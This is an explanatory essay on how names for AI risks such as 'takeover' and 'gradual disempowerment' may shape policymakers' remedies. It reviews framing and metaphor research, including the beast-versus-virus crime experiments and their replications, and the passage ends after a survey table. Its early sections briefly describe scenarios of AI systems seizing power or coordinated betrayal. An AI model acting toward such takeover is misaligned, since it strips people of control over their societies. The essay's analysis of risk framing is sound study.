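# How the names given to AI risks shape what policymakers think can be done

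## Labels, frames and the AI risks they name

Researchers, officials and journalists use names such as "takeover", "loss of control" and "gradual disempowerment" for the ways artificial intelligence (AI) could do very serious harm. Political scientists and psychologists have studied for decades whether the name people use for a problem affects what they want done about it, including for crime, disease and the environment. The question is especially relevant to AI because the worst harms in dispute have not happened, and policymakers know them mainly through other people's descriptions.

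One such harm is that people permanently lose the power to steer their economies and governments, and AI systems make the decisions that count. When this harm is called "AI takeover", the actor is an AI system, or several working together, and the change comes fast. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scenario as a relatively sudden loss of control that follows a jump in what AI can do or a coordinated betrayal. The remedies that fit this scenario focus on the AI system itself. Developers test it for dangerous abilities, train it to be honest and keep the means to switch it off.

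"Gradual disempowerment" describes people losing influence without a seizure of power or any other single decisive event, as firms, ministries and consumers each choose machines over people because the machines are cheaper or better. Testing a single model before release does little to prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues propose protecting human influence directly and measuring how much of it people have already lost. They also concede that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

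### Labels, frames and metaphors

A label is the word or short phrase people use for a problem. People can change a label without changing the thing it names. For example, Sinha (2026) recounts in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that US President Donald Trump argued at the United Nations in September 2026 for calling the most advanced AI "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

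A frame presents a problem in a way that stresses some of its causes, stakes or remedies over others. The communication scholar Robert Entman writes that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", and what a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes. Building a frame usually takes a whole speech or article, but Entman (1993) notes in *Framing* that a single term, such as "affirmative action", can also contain one. Once most people use such a term, a speaker who uses another risks losing credibility or confusing the audience.

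A metaphorical frame describes one thing as another. Psychologists have tested two such frames for crime, a virus and a beast, in experiments. People often use metaphorical frames for AI too. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked more than 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the phrase "AI is like", and sorted the answers into 20 common metaphors, including tool, thief, brain and god. These metaphors, together with how warm, competent and human-like each answer made AI seem, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI. This correlation doesn't show that the metaphors affect trust, because people who already distrust AI may be more likely to choose "thief".

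Two wordings can give the reader the same facts or different ones. In *Bounded Stories*, Shanahan et al. trace these two cases to separate research traditions, one on how writers present information and the other on which information they present.

The standard example of logically equivalent wording comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and Entman retells it. A disease threatens to kill 600 people. Program A will save 200 of them for certain. Program B offers a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so it also saves 200 on average. In the experiment, 72% chose Program A. When a second version described the same program as one under which 400 people will die, only 22% chose it.

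Wordings can also differ in which facts they stress. Entman gives the example of survey questions about AIDS. A majority of Americans supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. People could give both answers without being confused, because both concerns bear on the issue and each question brought one of them to mind.

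Nearly all labels for AI risk work by emphasizing some aspects of a risk over others. "Takeover" and "gradual disempowerment" imply different things about who acts and when, so someone who answers differently to the two may be responding sensibly to different information. The 50-point swing in the disease problem came from two descriptions of the same outcomes, so it is a poor guide to how much an AI label can change people's answers.

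### Why a name might lead to a remedy

Entman's account of framing gives one reason to expect the name of a risk to affect what policymakers think can be done about it. A frame can serve four functions: defining a problem, diagnosing its causes, passing moral judgment and suggesting remedies. In the Cold War frame, American news treated certain civil wars abroad as problems, identified communist rebels as the source, condemned their "atheistic aggression" and favored US support for the other side. A reader who accepted the first three judgments was already close to accepting the remedy. Resolve Philly (2022), a journalism organization, applies the same four functions to individual words. Its checklist has reporters ask whether a term hides the cause of a problem and so who is accountable for it.

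A frame can also exclude remedies. Entman writes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news presented two responses to Iraq: war soon, or sanctions with war probably to follow. The debate left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. But political leaders had already tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation, so the narrow coverage may have resulted from their choice of remedy rather than caused it. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone. For example, a reader with strong views on civil liberties may reject mandatory AIDS testing whatever the wording.

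The political scientist Deborah Stone approached the link between framing and policy through blame in "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989). A causal story is an account of how a problem came about. In a story of accident, nature or luck caused the harm and nobody is at fault. In a story of intention, someone knew of the harm and went ahead anyway. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter on Stone's scheme, gives the example of cigarette makers who kept selling after they had evidence of harm. Stories of neglect, which Stone calls inadvertent causes, cover ignorance, carelessness and well-meant policies with bad side effects. Stone's fourth category, mechanical causes, covers things with no will of their own that people design, program or train to produce certain results.

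The way people explain a harm might shape the remedies they consider. After an accident, a government can offer relief but has nobody to punish. It might respond to deliberate harm with prohibition and penalties, and to neglect with education, inspection or a bigger budget. Stone (2002) later described conflicts over causal stories as fights about "the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility".

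AI doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, and a label can change how a risk is classified. Because people design and train AI systems, the systems are a mechanical cause that traces back to their developers. Calling the risk "takeover" makes it a story of intention, with the AI as the culprit. "Gradual disempowerment" is closer to neglect, since many people each make a reasonable choice and nobody monitors the combined effect.

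The evidence that causal stories and remedies change together is weaker than the theory suggests. Conis and Hoenicke (2021), in *Measles, Media and Memory*, studied 309 articles on measles from two California newspapers across five decades. In the 1960s reporters treated the disease as an act of nature. Later they blamed an uninformed public and officials who cut budgets, and by the 2010s they blamed individuals who spread or believed misinformation about vaccines. Policy moved toward a larger federal role and state policies that gave local authorities more power to require vaccination. Stone regards stories of intention as typical of conservatives, so one might have expected policy to move in the opposite direction.

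In *One Health in the public mind*, Shanahan, Han and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at the link between how people define a problem and which solutions they propose. They surveyed Australians about why viruses were spilling over from animals to humans more often, and what should be done. Someone who blames sick animals might logically want culling or veterinary vaccines, while someone who blames biodiversity loss might want land conservation. Of 1,549 usable respondents, the 14% who mentioned humans, animals and the environment together were more likely to propose environmental solutions than those who mentioned only human causes. But the respondents chose their own definitions, so this link could exist without any influence from wording. Someone who cares about forests, for example, may mention them in answer to both questions.

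### Seriousness, preference and feasibility

People arguing about names often conflate three things a name might change. The first is how serious the problem seems. The second is remedy preference, meaning which policy a person chooses or ranks highest. The third is perceived efficacy, the belief that a remedy exists, that it would work and that those who must act can carry it out.

How serious a person thinks a risk is, which policy they prefer, and whether they expect any policy to work can vary independently. An official might regard AI takeover as the gravest threat of the century, prefer an international ban to a licensing scheme, and expect neither to work because rival states would carry on in secret. A more alarming label might make the risk seem more serious to the official without changing which policy they prefer. It might even lower their confidence that any policy could work.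 *Problem-Framing*, an article on environmental problems, warns that the way people come to understand such issues too often overwhelms and discourages them. A study that measures only how worried people are therefore provides no evidence about which policy they would back, or whether they think any policy could succeed.

### How to read a survey experiment

Correlations like those in the AI metaphor study and the Australian survey don't show whether the words or the opinion came first. A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents different wordings. With enough people, the groups will be similar on average in age, politics and everything else, so researchers can attribute a difference in answers to the wording, within the limits of chance.

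The simplest result is a percentage-point difference. If 40% of one group and 50% of another favor a ban, the difference is ten points, though it can also be described as a 25% increase, which sounds larger. The gap that chance alone can produce depends heavily on group size. With 500 people in each group and opinion split near the middle, it can easily be up to about six points.

Researchers often report results from rating scales as a standardized effect size, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. For example, in *Participatory Research to Build Narrative Power*, an experiment on whom people blame for the cost and complexity of health care, the control group rated patients' blame at 2.33 on average, while a group that saw a narrative about unaffordable care rated it at 2.05. The standard deviation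 was about 1.10, so the effect is 0.28 / 1.10, or roughly 0.25. By a convention from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The p-value for that comparison was 0.004, meaning that a gap at least this big would occur about four times in a thousand if the narrative had no effect. Blame on patients was higher, at 2.48, with a different narrative in the same experiment, but chance could readily explain that difference (p = 0.246).

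A low p-value can make a result look stronger than it is if the researchers measured many things and reported only the ones that changed. Replication is therefore important, whether the same team or another repeats the experiment on new people. If the effect shrinks the second time, it deserves less weight than the original result alone would justify. Experiments can also be unrealistic because a respondent may see a single wording once, whereas in politics people meet opposing frames of the same problem, a condition known as frame competition.

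### AI pathways and misleading labels

A pathway is a sequence of events by which AI could lead to serious harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends going through a pathway step by step and asking what would enable or prevent each transition, since blocking an essential one lowers the risk from that pathway, though other routes may stay open. The names that come up most often are these:

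- Takeover: AI systems seize power against human wishes. Most accounts picture this as sudden, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) counts the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord among those who do.
- Gradual disempowerment: people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, with no coordinated seizure of power.
- Loss of control: a policy term for situations in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.
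- Misuse: people deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance in cyberattacks or to make new biological weapons.
- Power concentration: a small group of people uses AI to gain power at everyone else's expense.

The boundaries between these labels are blurred, most of all for loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines "gradual loss of control" as a build-up of lesser disruptions that weakens society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. Yet the pathway it maps for this risk is a version of gradual disempowerment, in which AI takes over people's jobs until they cannot afford to live. The paper discusses remedies that come late in the sequence, such as managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met, because most people want the capable AI that starts it.

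A label is misleading if it leads people to infer something false about a pathway, so that they favor remedies that do not fit it or dismiss ones that do. A label can be ugly, vivid or frightening without being misleading. Sinha argues that "hallucination", the common word for a chatbot's false statements, is misleading. The word implies a mind that normally perceives the truth and has briefly failed to, but the system produces true and false sentences by the same process. An experiment could settle whether readers actually draw that inference.

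Assumptions about pace can mislead people in a similar way. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which catalogs the reasoning of participants in debates about AI risk, records the argument that an AI catastrophe is not credible because AI progress is gradual, with no path to a sudden leap to human-level ability. This conclusion follows only if every catastrophe has to be sudden. Someone who knew the danger only as "takeover" might well assume that, and would then see no reason to guard against a slow catastrophe. The catalog does not establish that the word led anyone to make this assumption.

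There are broadly three views on how much names matter for policy. The first is that a name determines the remedy, because people who accept a description of a problem choose policies that fit it. The second is that facts and prior opinions outweigh names, so a new label changes little once people know what is at stake and where their own side stands. The third is that names matter mainly once legislators write them into law, because a term's legal definition then determines which systems and events the law covers.

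## The view that a name selects the remedy: the crime experiments

In the 1970s Donald Schön, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied to public policy the idea that a name selects the remedy. In *Generative metaphor* (1979), he argued that the main difficulties in social policy "have more to do with problem setting than with problem solving". Officials put most of their effort into comparing ways to reach a goal, but by then they have already decided what kind of problem they face, often by thinking of it as something more familiar.

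Schön's main example is slum housing. As the Encyclopedia of World Problems summarizes it, planners who see a slum as a blight or disease look for a medical remedy, which may include surgery to remove it. In practice, that means demolition. Planners who see it as a natural community try to improve the life already there.

Schön called such metaphors generative because they produce new ideas about what to do. In one of the chapter's cases, from product design, researchers were struggling with a synthetic-bristle paintbrush that spread paint unevenly. One of them remarked that a paintbrush is a kind of pump, and they began to study the spaces between the bristles, where the paint flows. Schön claimed that officials already think in metaphors, usually without noticing.

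### How people could carry a remedy over

Research on analogy suggests how this might work. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed that people understand an analogy by mapping what they know about a familiar subject, the base, onto another, the target. They match things by the role each plays, whether or not they look alike. In *Analogy* (2025), Gentner adds that people favor connected systems of relations, such as a cause together with its effects, over isolated similarities.

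If crime is a beast, the criminal is the animal, the residents are its prey and the police are hunters. A beast does harm because it is loose among people, and the harm stops when someone catches it. The comparison links the cause to the cure, so a reader who accepts it gets both, and arrest and prison seem the natural response. If crime is a virus, catching one carrier does not end the epidemic, so the reader looks for the source and for ways to protect people who are not yet infected, such as better schools and more jobs.

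The psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky tested the premise of this account in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011). They asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real virus or a real wild beast. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and limit its spread through measures such as vaccines, hygiene and public education.

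The metaphor may also change which crimes people picture. In a pilot study for *Metaphor and Memory*, Cox and Thibodeau found that people considered drug use a better example of a crime virus and murder a better example of a crime beast. Someone who reads "beast" and pictures murders has a sensible reason to want more police.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also cite a case from the criminologist George Kelling. A serial rapist attacked 11 girls over 15 months while the police, hoping to trap him, withheld information that could have prevented some of the attacks. Kelling argued that the police neglected their duty to protect the community because they saw themselves as hunters. They might have withheld the information for tactical reasons however they saw themselves, so the case illustrates the theory without testing it.

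If people get their remedies from the comparison a name suggests, as the theory holds, the name of an AI risk may affect whether they think of any remedy, as well as which one they prefer. "Takeover" recalls coups and hostile bids for companies, in which there is a plotter to detect and stop. "Gradual disempowerment" does not recall any familiar problem with a familiar cure, so people who know the risk by that name may fail to think of a remedy and may conclude that none exists.

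### The city of Addison

For their first experiment on crime, Thibodeau and Boroditsky recruited 485 students at Stanford University and the University of California, Merced. Each student read a short report about Addison, an invented city where yearly crimes had risen from 46,177 to more than 55,000 in three years and murders from 330 to more than 500. Both versions of the report gave the same figures, but one described crime as a "wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighborhood, while the other described it as a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighborhood.

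The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, and reform, such as better schools or less poverty. Enforcement made up 74% of the answers from students who read the beast version and 56% of the answers from those who read the virus version. The metaphor changed the size of the majority for enforcement, but most students in both groups favored it.

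The second experiment, run online, varied only one word, describing crime as either a "beast" or a "virus" ravaging Addison. Among the 253 people whose answers Thibodeau and Boroditsky analyzed, 71% of beast readers and 54% of virus readers proposed enforcement. Nearly a third of the answers were only requests for more police, which could mean more arrests or more prevention. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified these ambiguous answers using replies to another survey question, about what role a police officer should play in Addison. The share proposing enforcement then fell to 59% among beast readers and 37% among virus readers, so the one-word change did alter which approach the majority favored.

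The words "beast" and "virus" affected what people wanted done about crime only when they described crime. To test whether seeing the word was enough, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had 236 people supply a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read the report with no metaphor in it. The two groups proposed enforcement about equally often, 64% and 65%.

In the fourth experiment, 178 people chose which of four topics they would investigate before advising the city: schools and youth programs, the economy, the police, or prisons. Of those who read the beast version, 40% chose the police or prisons, compared with 22% of those who read the virus version. This early preference could reinforce itself, because people who look first at the police will mostly learn about policing.

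The fifth experiment kept this task but moved the metaphor from the first sentence of the report to the last, and the effect disappeared. Now 31% of beast readers and 36% of virus readers chose police or prisons, a difference well within chance. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that people use the metaphor to interpret whatever they read next, because a metaphor that simply brought a ready-made set of ideas to mind should have worked best when it was fresh. A reader already thinking of a virus, for instance, may picture an immune system on reading that the city's "defense systems have weakened". By the same reasoning, a name in the title of a policy briefing should matter more than the same name in its conclusion.

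Few readers thought the metaphor had influenced them. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked which part of the report had mattered most, most people named the crime statistics, and only 3% to 15%, depending on the experiment, named the metaphor. People may have cited the statistics because that sounds more rational, so in a follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), Thibodeau and Boroditsky tested whether participants remembered the metaphor. About half could not, and their answers about crime matched the metaphor as often as the answers of people who could.

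In the 2011 paper, the metaphor appeared to have a larger effect than party politics. It moved answers by 18 to 22 points in the second and fourth experiments, whereas Republicans proposed enforcement 8 points more often than other respondents. In the 2013 follow-up, in which 939 people ranked four or five listed policies, the party gap was larger. Enforcement came first for 42% of beast readers and 31% of virus readers, a gap of 11 points, compared with 23 points between Republicans and Democrats. Republicans also showed no sign of following the metaphor, perhaps because their views on crime were already firm.

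The list of options mattered more than the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky added neighborhood watch programs to the list in two of the three ranking experiments and counted them as enforcement, though raters had placed them close to the middle. The share of people choosing enforcement rose by about 31 percentage points.

### A failure to replicate

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) argued in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* that this evidence was inconclusive. Readers were never given a version of the report without a metaphor for crime, so it was unclear whether "beast" had raised support for enforcement or "virus" had lowered it. The report also contained many other metaphors, such as a city that had "succumbed" and needed to "regain its strength", so the single word may not have caused the effect by itself. And nobody had asked readers for their views before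 they read about Addison.

Steen and colleagues wrote six versions of the report. These described crime as a beast, a virus or a "problem", and either kept the original wording or removed the supporting metaphors. The first two experiments were a Dutch one with 253 people, whose report was set in the real city of Almere, and an American one with 259. In both, participants ranked five policies before and after reading. A third experiment, with 252 Americans, dropped the first ranking in case it had influenced the second. The fourth repeated this design with 1,026 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting what researchers conventionally call a small effect.

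Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor in any of their four experiments. They counted how many of each reader's top two policies were enforcement measures, giving a score from 0 to 2. In the largest experiment, the average was 1.05 for people who read that crime was a beast, 1.09 for those who read that it was a virus and 1.10 for those who read that it was a problem. Removing the supporting metaphors made no difference. They also found no effect when they looked only at first choices, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky had done.

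Reading about crime did change people's answers, whichever word the report used. In the American experiment with two rankings, the average score rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterward. Steen and colleagues suggest that information about rising crime itself pushes people toward enforcement. But more policing may be a reasonable response to the rapid increase in crime that the report describes, and three of the five policies counted as enforcement. Some of the shift may also come from the change of subject, since the first ranking was about the country's ten top cities and the second was about Addison.

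### The reply and the disputed policy

Thibodeau and Boroditsky responded that public opinion had changed between the two sets of experiments. For *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), they asked 242 people to rate the five policies on a scale from 0 (entirely reform) to 100 (entirely enforcement). Neighborhood watch programs scored 37, down from 59 in their earlier ratings from 35 people. Scores for the other four policies had barely changed. Steen and colleagues had followed the old ratings, so by this argument they had counted neighborhood watch programs as enforcement when people now saw them as reform.

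To test this, Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined 350 readers from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with 526 new ones. When they counted neighborhood watch as enforcement, as in the old classification, readers who saw crime described as a virus seemed more likely to choose enforcement than those who saw it described as a beast, the opposite of what the theory predicts. When they counted it as reform, 34.0% of beast readers and 29.6% of virus readers chose enforcement.

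That gap of 4.4 points is weak evidence. In a simple comparison of groups this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about one time in six. Thibodeau and Boroditsky report a p-value of 0.041 from a statistical model that adjusts for party, age and sex. But the model allows the metaphor's effect to differ between men and women, and the p-value is for the effect on women. The estimated effect on men is almost exactly zero.

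Almost all of the difference came from neighborhood watch, which 31.6% of virus readers and 20.3% of beast readers ranked first, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. But among those who chose one of the other four policies, 43% of each group chose enforcement. In the 2013 experiments, leaving out those who chose neighborhood watch had not weakened the effect. The new classification is defensible because it rests on the judgments of separate raters, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky adopted it after Steen and colleagues had published, and the direction of the result depended on it.

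They therefore ran another experiment without the disputed policy, asking 521 participants to choose between more street patrols and educational reform. Most people in both groups chose patrols, including 61.0% of those who read about crime as a beast and 53.4% of those who read about it as a virus. The reported p-value of 0.039 comes from testing whether more than half of all answers matched the metaphor. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.08, so this result is suggestive at best. Republicans chose patrols 22 percentage points more often than Democrats.

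Thibodeau and Boroditsky also rejected "problem" as a neutral comparison. On a 100-point scale of how severe each wording made crime seem, raters gave "problem" 58, "beast" 80 and "virus" 78. "Horrific problem" scored 81, but people found it a much more ordinary phrase than either metaphor. Replacing a metaphor with a plain word therefore changes several things at once, which is a good reason to doubt that any wording can serve as a neutral baseline. It does not explain why people who read "beast" and people who read "virus" gave such similar answers in Steen and colleagues' experiments.

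Their point about sample size is stronger. Even the largest of those experiments had only about 175 people for each version of the report, and with groups that small, chance alone would produce a gap of five points or more about a third of the time. Steen and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with an 18-point effect, but their experiments could have missed a five-point effect.

### Later tests

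In Germany, Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, used the original open question again and gave a translated report to 115 students and graduates. Among participants whose answers clearly favored one approach, 43% of those who read the beast version and 24% of those who read the virus version proposed enforcement. They consider this a successful replication. Their test counted only differences in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value, and left out the quarter of participants who proposed both kinds of measure equally. When they divided those answers between the two categories, as the original study had done, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

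Two further experiments, reported in *How viruses and beasts affect our opinions (or not)* (2015), tested whether a metaphor has more influence when a writer extends it. Participants (354 in one experiment and 361 in the other) read crime reports with increasing numbers of beast or virus expressions, then rated how effective various policies would be. More metaphor made little difference to the ratings. One experiment showed a slight trend toward policies that fit the metaphor, but only after the researchers took political party into account, and the other showed a trend in the ratings of policies that did not fit it.

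In *Extended Metaphors are Very Persuasive*, Thibodeau, Berretta and Iyiewuare tested whether a metaphor has more effect when the proposed remedies continue it. They gave 988 people short texts on ten issues, including crime, cheating and housing, with two possible remedies for each. When the remedies were in plain language, the choice of metaphor shifted responses by about 3 points on average. The shift grew to about 10 points when each remedy continued the matching metaphor, so that people could "treat" crime by reforming schools or "attack" it with street patrols. When the researchers swapped the verbs, so that people could "attack" crime by reforming schools, the metaphors had no detectable effect.

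This suggests that a name is more persuasive when the remedy shares its language. Thibodeau and colleagues acknowledge that some of the larger shift may come from simple word matching, since "treat" sounds right after "virus" whatever the treatment is. This may matter little in politics, because advocates usually choose the words for both the problem and their solution.

The result for crime does not carry over to every subject. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* tested descriptions of loan fraud as an enemy, a virus or an issue, and the choice of word had no effect on support for policy. In one of its two experiments, people with no experience of fraud saw it as more severe when it was called an enemy rather than an issue. A label can therefore make a problem seem more serious without increasing support for action. Results often vary in this field, and the review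 *Framing social policy preferences* reports clear effects in only about 30% of studies.

### How much of the effect survives

Each percentage in the table is the share of readers who gave enforcement as their answer or first choice, and a negative gap means virus readers favored it more. The reports relied mainly on a single word for the metaphor, except in the first experiment of 2011, where it ran through several phrases, and in the German study.

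| Experiment | Task | Beast | Virus | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, first experiment | Write a remedy | 74% | 56% | 18 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, single word | Write a remedy | 71% | 54% | 17 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, metaphor first | Pick a topic to investigate | 40% | 22% | 18 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, metaphor last | Pick a topic to investigate | 31% | 36% | −5 |
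| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013 | Rank four or five policies | 42% | 31% | 11 |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, largest experiment, original text | Rank five policies | 52% | 58% | −6 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, combined data, new classification | Rank five policies | 34% | 30% | 4 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015 | Choose between two policies | 61% | 53% | 8 |
| Christmann and Göhring, 2016, mixed answers divided | Write a remedy | 45% | 32% | 13 |
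| Thibodeau and colleagues, plain answers | Choose between two policies | 48% | 41% | 7 |

When people choose from a list of policies, the best estimate is that the name shifts their choices by roughly five points, though it may have no effect. The gaps are larger when people have to come up with a remedy themselves, but the evidence comes only from two American experiments by one team and a small German study. The exception is the 2011 experiment in which people chose a topic from a list and the gap was still 18 points. It had only 178 participants, and no later study has repeated it in that form.

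If the pattern is real, a metaphor mostly affects which remedies people think of, and much of its influence fades once they can see the alternatives. Ministers and legislators usually choose from options that someone else has drafted, so a name would most affect the advisers and researchers who draft them. That is a reason not to dismiss the effect for AI, where people are still working out the options and, for gradual disempowerment in particular, have no settled list.

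The Addison experiments are also limited evidence about how policymakers decide. Participants read one description of a fictional city, saw no opposing description and answered within minutes, with no consequences for themselves or anyone else. The description contained crime figures but almost nothing about causes, so participants had little besides the metaphor to help them choose between police and schools. A real city council would know which crimes had increased and where, and what each policy would cost.

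The crime experiments also provide little evidence about perceived efficacy. Participants in most of them proposed a policy or picked the best one, which does not show whether they expected it to work. In *How viruses and beasts affect our opinions (or not)*, people rated how effective each policy would be, but each experiment compared texts that used the same metaphor to different extents. The ratings therefore cannot show whether one name makes people more confident than another that a policy will work.

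How far these findings apply outside the laboratory may depend on how much people already know about the subject. Christmann and Göhring mention another of their studies, on German political controversies such as the refugee crisis and radical Islamism, in which metaphors influenced people's attitudes and judgments of policy only when they knew little about the subject beforehand.

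## The view that facts and prior opinions outweigh names

Skeptics can accept that a single word changed some answers about an invented city and still expect wording to have little effect in a real dispute, where people know more. Studies of many other political issues and a 2026 experiment on wording about AI also support their view, so it does not depend on the failed replication of the crime experiments.

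### What pooled experiments show

In their meta-analysis *Real, but Limited* (2022), Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner combined the results of 138 experiments on political framing. They found medium-sized effects on people's attitudes but negligible effects on behavior, and only small effects when people encountered competing frames.

Most framing experiments change much more than a name, so the medium-sized effect on attitudes is weaker evidence for the power of names than it looks. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman's *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions* cites a review of 372 political framing experiments, only 10% of which compared logically equivalent wordings. Most of the others gave readers different facts, ideas or arguments.

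A second meta-analysis comes closer to isolating the effect of the words. In *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019) pooled 91 experiments with 34,783 participants. Each experiment compared a metaphorical description of a political issue with a non-metaphorical one. They left out the 2011 crime experiments, which had no non-metaphorical version.

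In 55 of the experiments, the metaphor consisted of particular words, such as "under fire" and "casualties" in a text about the euro crisis, and the average standardized effect was 0.04. In the other 36, the metaphor shaped the whole message, with or without metaphorical vocabulary, as when news coverage treats an election as a military campaign and focuses on the candidates' tactics. The average effect in this group was 0.22. If opinion were evenly divided, an effect of 0.04 would move fewer than 2 people in 100, and one of 0.22 would move about 9.

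Brugman and colleagues suggest that whole-message metaphors had larger effects because they changed the logic of the text, whereas the other experiments changed only a few words. This fits the skeptics' view, since an article about a candidate's tactics also contains different information from one about the candidate's proposals. But names could still matter, because a single word like "takeover" may bring a whole story to mind. These experiments do not show whether such a label works more like an isolated metaphor or a rewritten article.

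Metaphorical words also had a larger average effect on beliefs, such as who is to blame or how threatening something is (0.27), than on attitudes, which include policy preferences (0.03). The figure for beliefs comes from only 16 experiments and is imprecise. Metaphorical words had no reliable effect on what people intended to do. Only one of the 91 experiments measured anything close to perceived efficacy, and it measured people's confidence in their own ability to work out the truth in politics.

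The true effects may be even smaller. Two of three statistical checks found signs that studies with large effects were more likely to be published. Also, when an experiment included several frames or answers, Brugman and colleagues counted only the first, so their averages mostly describe people who had not yet heard the other side.

### More alarm, same support for the policy

Sahn and colleagues tested separately whether wording changes how people see a problem and whether it changes their support for a solution. In January 2020 they surveyed 3,510 American adults about four issues: access to hospitals, drinking water, high school completion and debris in the sea. Some participants read only about a problem. For the hospital issue, half of this group read that 20% of Americans live too far from a hospital to get adequate emergency care, and the other half read that 80% live close enough.

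Averaged over the four issues, the negative version raised anger by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, perceived seriousness by 0.48 points and the priority people wanted the government to give the problem by 0.28 points.

Other participants read the same problem statement, followed by a proposed policy costing $10 billion a year. The negative version described the policy as cutting the share of people living too far from a hospital from 20% to 10%, and the positive version as raising the share living close enough from 80% to 90%. Support for the two versions was almost identical on all four issues. The negative version opened with the same bleak statistic that had made the first set of participants angrier, so any extra alarm it caused did not increase support.

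The experiment does not show whether a name could change which remedy people prefer, because each participant judged only one proposal.

### Opponents, parties and prior knowledge

Competition between frames weakens their effects because each side supplies considerations that the other leaves out. For example, Americans support fracking (extracting gas and oil by fracturing rock) less after reading arguments about environmental harm and more after reading arguments about jobs and energy security. When they read both together, the effects largely cancel out, though not for every pair of arguments.

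Party loyalty can instead cause a message to strengthen the opinion it was meant to change. For *Reality Bites* (2015), Bechtel, Hainmueller and colleagues ran an experiment in Switzerland in the week before a November 2010 referendum on automatically deporting foreign residents who committed certain crimes. The right-wing Swiss People's Party had sponsored the proposal and presented it as a matter of public safety, while the Social Democrats opposed it as a violation of human rights.

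Bechtel and colleagues showed a representative sample of voters one side's argument, a party's position, both or neither. Across all voters, no message had a robust effect on support for the proposal. Supporters of the People's Party became more favorable even when the message came from the other side, and Social Democrats, if anything, became less favorable whichever message they saw. The messages seem to have reminded people which side they were on.

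Knowledge should also protect people against frames, because well-informed voters have usually heard the arguments already, hold more settled opinions and can think of objections. The Swiss results fit this only partly. Among supporters of the People's Party, the messages hardened opinion most in people who knew little about politics, but among Social Democrats mainly in those who knew more.

Results like these don't rule out framing effects, because a frame that has already persuaded everyone it is going to persuade will have no effect in a new experiment. Swiss voters had just lived through an intense campaign, whose frames may have shaped opinion months earlier. The experiment measured only what one more message could add. By contrast, most voters have probably never heard the term "gradual disempowerment", and they have no party line on it to follow.

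### An experiment on human-like language about AI

Critics often object to language that treats an AI system as a person, such as the verbs "think" and "decide". They worry that it distorts what the public believes and which policies it wants. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes readers' beliefs about AI in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Their question is relevant to names for AI risk because "takeover" also presents an AI system as someone who acts.

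Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans with no background in computer science or AI. After excluding people who did poorly on a reading test, they had 815 participants. Of these, 718 read one of four packets. Each packet had seven or eight pages of excerpts from three articles about either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch.

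Hou and colleagues edited each set of articles into a human-like version and a plain one with the same content. In one passage, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The plain versions also tended to present AI as a tool people use. Participants therefore read much more of the wording than they would in a single label.

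The remaining 97 participants read a "Doomsday" packet about the dangers of AI. Participants answered questions before and after reading, including whether humans might lose control of AI, how much safety testing can achieve and whether AI is good for society. The table gives the change in each group's average on five-point scales. A positive number means more worry about losing control, more confidence in testing or a more favorable view of AI's effect on society.

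| Packet | Readers | Worry about losing control | Confidence in safety testing | View of AI's effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | 175 | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain | 162 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | 191 | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | 190 | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Doomsday | 97 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

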